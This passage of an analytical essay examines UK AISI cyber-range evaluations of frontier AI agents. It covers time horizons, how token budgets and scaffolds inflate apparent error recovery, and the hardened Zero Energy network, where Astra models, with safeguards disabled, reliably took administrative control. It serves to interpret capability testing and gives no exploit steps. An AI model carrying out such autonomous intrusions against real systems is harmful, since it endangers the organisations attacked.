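AISI also tracks a "time horizon" on shorter tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

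Longer tasks offer more opportunities for error, so an agent can extend its time horizon either by repairing more of its errors or by making fewer. A longer horizon alone therefore doesn't show that recovery has improved. Suppose an agent makes errors at a steady rate, and any error it doesn't repair ends the task. Its time horizon is then inversely proportional to the rate of unrepaired errors. An agent that goes from repairing 80% of its errors to repairing 90% halves that rate and doubles its horizon. Making half as many errors while still repairing 80% of them has the same effect.

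Either kind of progress would therefore fit the trend, and AISI does not attribute the trend to better handling of mistakes. The estimates are also rough, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

The measure has also nearly reached its ceiling. Only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The model hadn't changed, so its earlier failures on that task came from running out of tokens.

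### How larger token budgets help

A token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write in one run. Every failed attempt uses part of it, so an agent with a larger budget can make more mistakes before the run ends. This can look like better recovery even if the agent is no better at dealing with errors.

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each attempt at a step works half the time, and the agent retries after a failure without diagnosing it. It finishes 35% of its attacks with a budget of 60 attempts and 97% with 80. The extra attempts account for the whole increase, but someone comparing the two scores might conclude that the agent had learned to recover. An agent whose attempts work 60% of the time would finish about 88% of its attacks with 60 attempts.

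Real agents gain less from blind retries because their attempts often repeat the same mistake, as with the 243 files that had the same wrong marker. Even so, the token budget affects results greatly. On The Last Ones, AISI found that models were still making progress as they approached the limit of 100 million tokens, so the average number of steps they completed depended partly on that limit.

Unequal token budgets also complicate comparisons with older models. AISI ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on The Last Ones with only 10 million tokens, a tenth of what the newest models had. A fair comparison has to use only each model's first 10 million tokens, even though the newer models did much more after that.

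McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), from AISI and two universities, studied the effect of budgets more systematically in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, including The Last Ones and 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Larger budgets substantially raised scores in security and several other fields. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably.

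The newer models' advantage at the same budget is better evidence of improved recovery than the overall rise, because a larger budget can't explain it. They may have repeated themselves less or kept better track of what they had tried, and either would count as better recovery. But a model that knows how to solve a hard task may also need many tokens to carry out the solution, even if little goes wrong.

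The test setup also did some of the recovery for the models. When the context became too long, the scaffold replaced older text with a summary. After each submitted answer, it prompted the model to refine the answer or try a substantially different approach, for up to 999 submissions. It ended a run early if a second model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent. In half of the runs on the five benchmarks outside security, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was right. With this feedback, a model doesn't have to notice its own failure, and the prompt to try something different could lead it to backtrack.

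McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions improved scores on all five of those benchmarks. Telling the model whether it was right helped most on difficult exam questions and software repair. The researchers left the two security tests out of this analysis because AISI had collected their data separately. In those tests, agents learned whether they had completed the task but got no feedback on partial progress, so they still had to detect most failures themselves.

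Splitting an evaluation's budget among several separate attempts helped most on exam questions and medical conversations, and least on tasks where the model works in an environment that keeps its earlier changes. An intrusion is much closer to a task in that kind of environment. An agent that restarts a long attack loses the passwords and access it has gained, so continuing from a partial success can be more useful than a fresh attempt.

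McFadyen and colleagues also warn that two tests can produce similar curves of success against tokens while giving agents very different opportunities to recover. A curve may level off because the model cannot make further progress, or because the evaluator limited the number of turns. This makes it risky to infer a change in recovery from scores that different teams published in different years. The 2024 Cybench agent, for example, had to stop after 15 rounds, which would give even a model that was good at recovery few chances to recover.

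Newer models don't always work for as long as they are allowed to. On the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitGym, for instance, Claude Opus 4.7 ended its attempts much sooner than the older Opus 4.6 and solved fewer tasks. Recovery has therefore not improved with every release, even though the best scores kept rising.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, removes one of the main weaknesses of the earlier tests, which was that an agent that reached a dead end could rely on there being a way through. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network that went through a security design review and has no deliberately planted route for an attacker.

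The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that protects individual machines. The agents began without login details for the network and were told only to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section.

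| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in the testing infrastructure cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

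These scores are the hardest from this period to explain without good recovery. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate is unlikely to be below about 78%, whereas the best model on The Last Ones finished only 6 runs in 10. An agent looking for an unknown route will guess wrong many times, and one that couldn't get past its wrong guesses would have failed at least some of the runs. The median run also took almost three times as long as the fastest, as we would expect if the agent hit more dead ends in some runs than in others but eventually got past them all.

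AISI's description of the agents' behaviour is closer to direct evidence. According to the technical report, as quoted by Zorz, the agents "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and combined what they learned from different systems. They also built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before.

Several of these activities are forms of error recovery. An agent can repair a tool only after noticing that it doesn't work, and an agent that runs an experiment can learn from a negative result. The GPT-4 agents of 2024, by contrast, typically chose one type of attack and kept trying variations of it.

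However, some of the new behaviour may be due to the range. The earlier ranges contained planted weaknesses, so agents had less need to do original research. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the same network suggests that the models also differ, but the Astra models may simply have had better ideas from the start. The quoted passage is a general description and gives no count of wrong hypotheses or failed repairs. An evaluator would need to compare such counts for all three models to show that the Astra models recovered better.

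The jump from no successes to complete success probably exaggerates the difference between the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI believes GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

Only speed and cost still show a difference between the two Astra models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was about 36% of GPT-6 Astra's. The totals don't show whether it made fewer mistakes, recovered from them faster or simply ran faster.

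The test was also easier than a real intrusion in several ways. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the publicly available versions would do. The machines had automated protection, but no security team investigated alerts or removed the intruder, so GPT-6 Astra had a median of almost two days to correct its mistakes without anyone responding. The network was small, had no cloud systems or real users, and lacked the latest security updates and some of Windows' usual protections.

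A misconfigured router also helped the agents. It let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, as Zorz explains. This removed an early stage at which some runs might have failed.

These conditions limit how far the results apply to real companies, but they don't obviously explain why the Astra models succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol failed. AISI also considers the results a minimum, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them. According to Thesis9, the next version of the range will have separate tests for agents starting outside the network and agents starting from an existing foothold. The misconfigured router let agents skip the stage of getting into the network, so comparing the two tests should show how often they fail at that stage.
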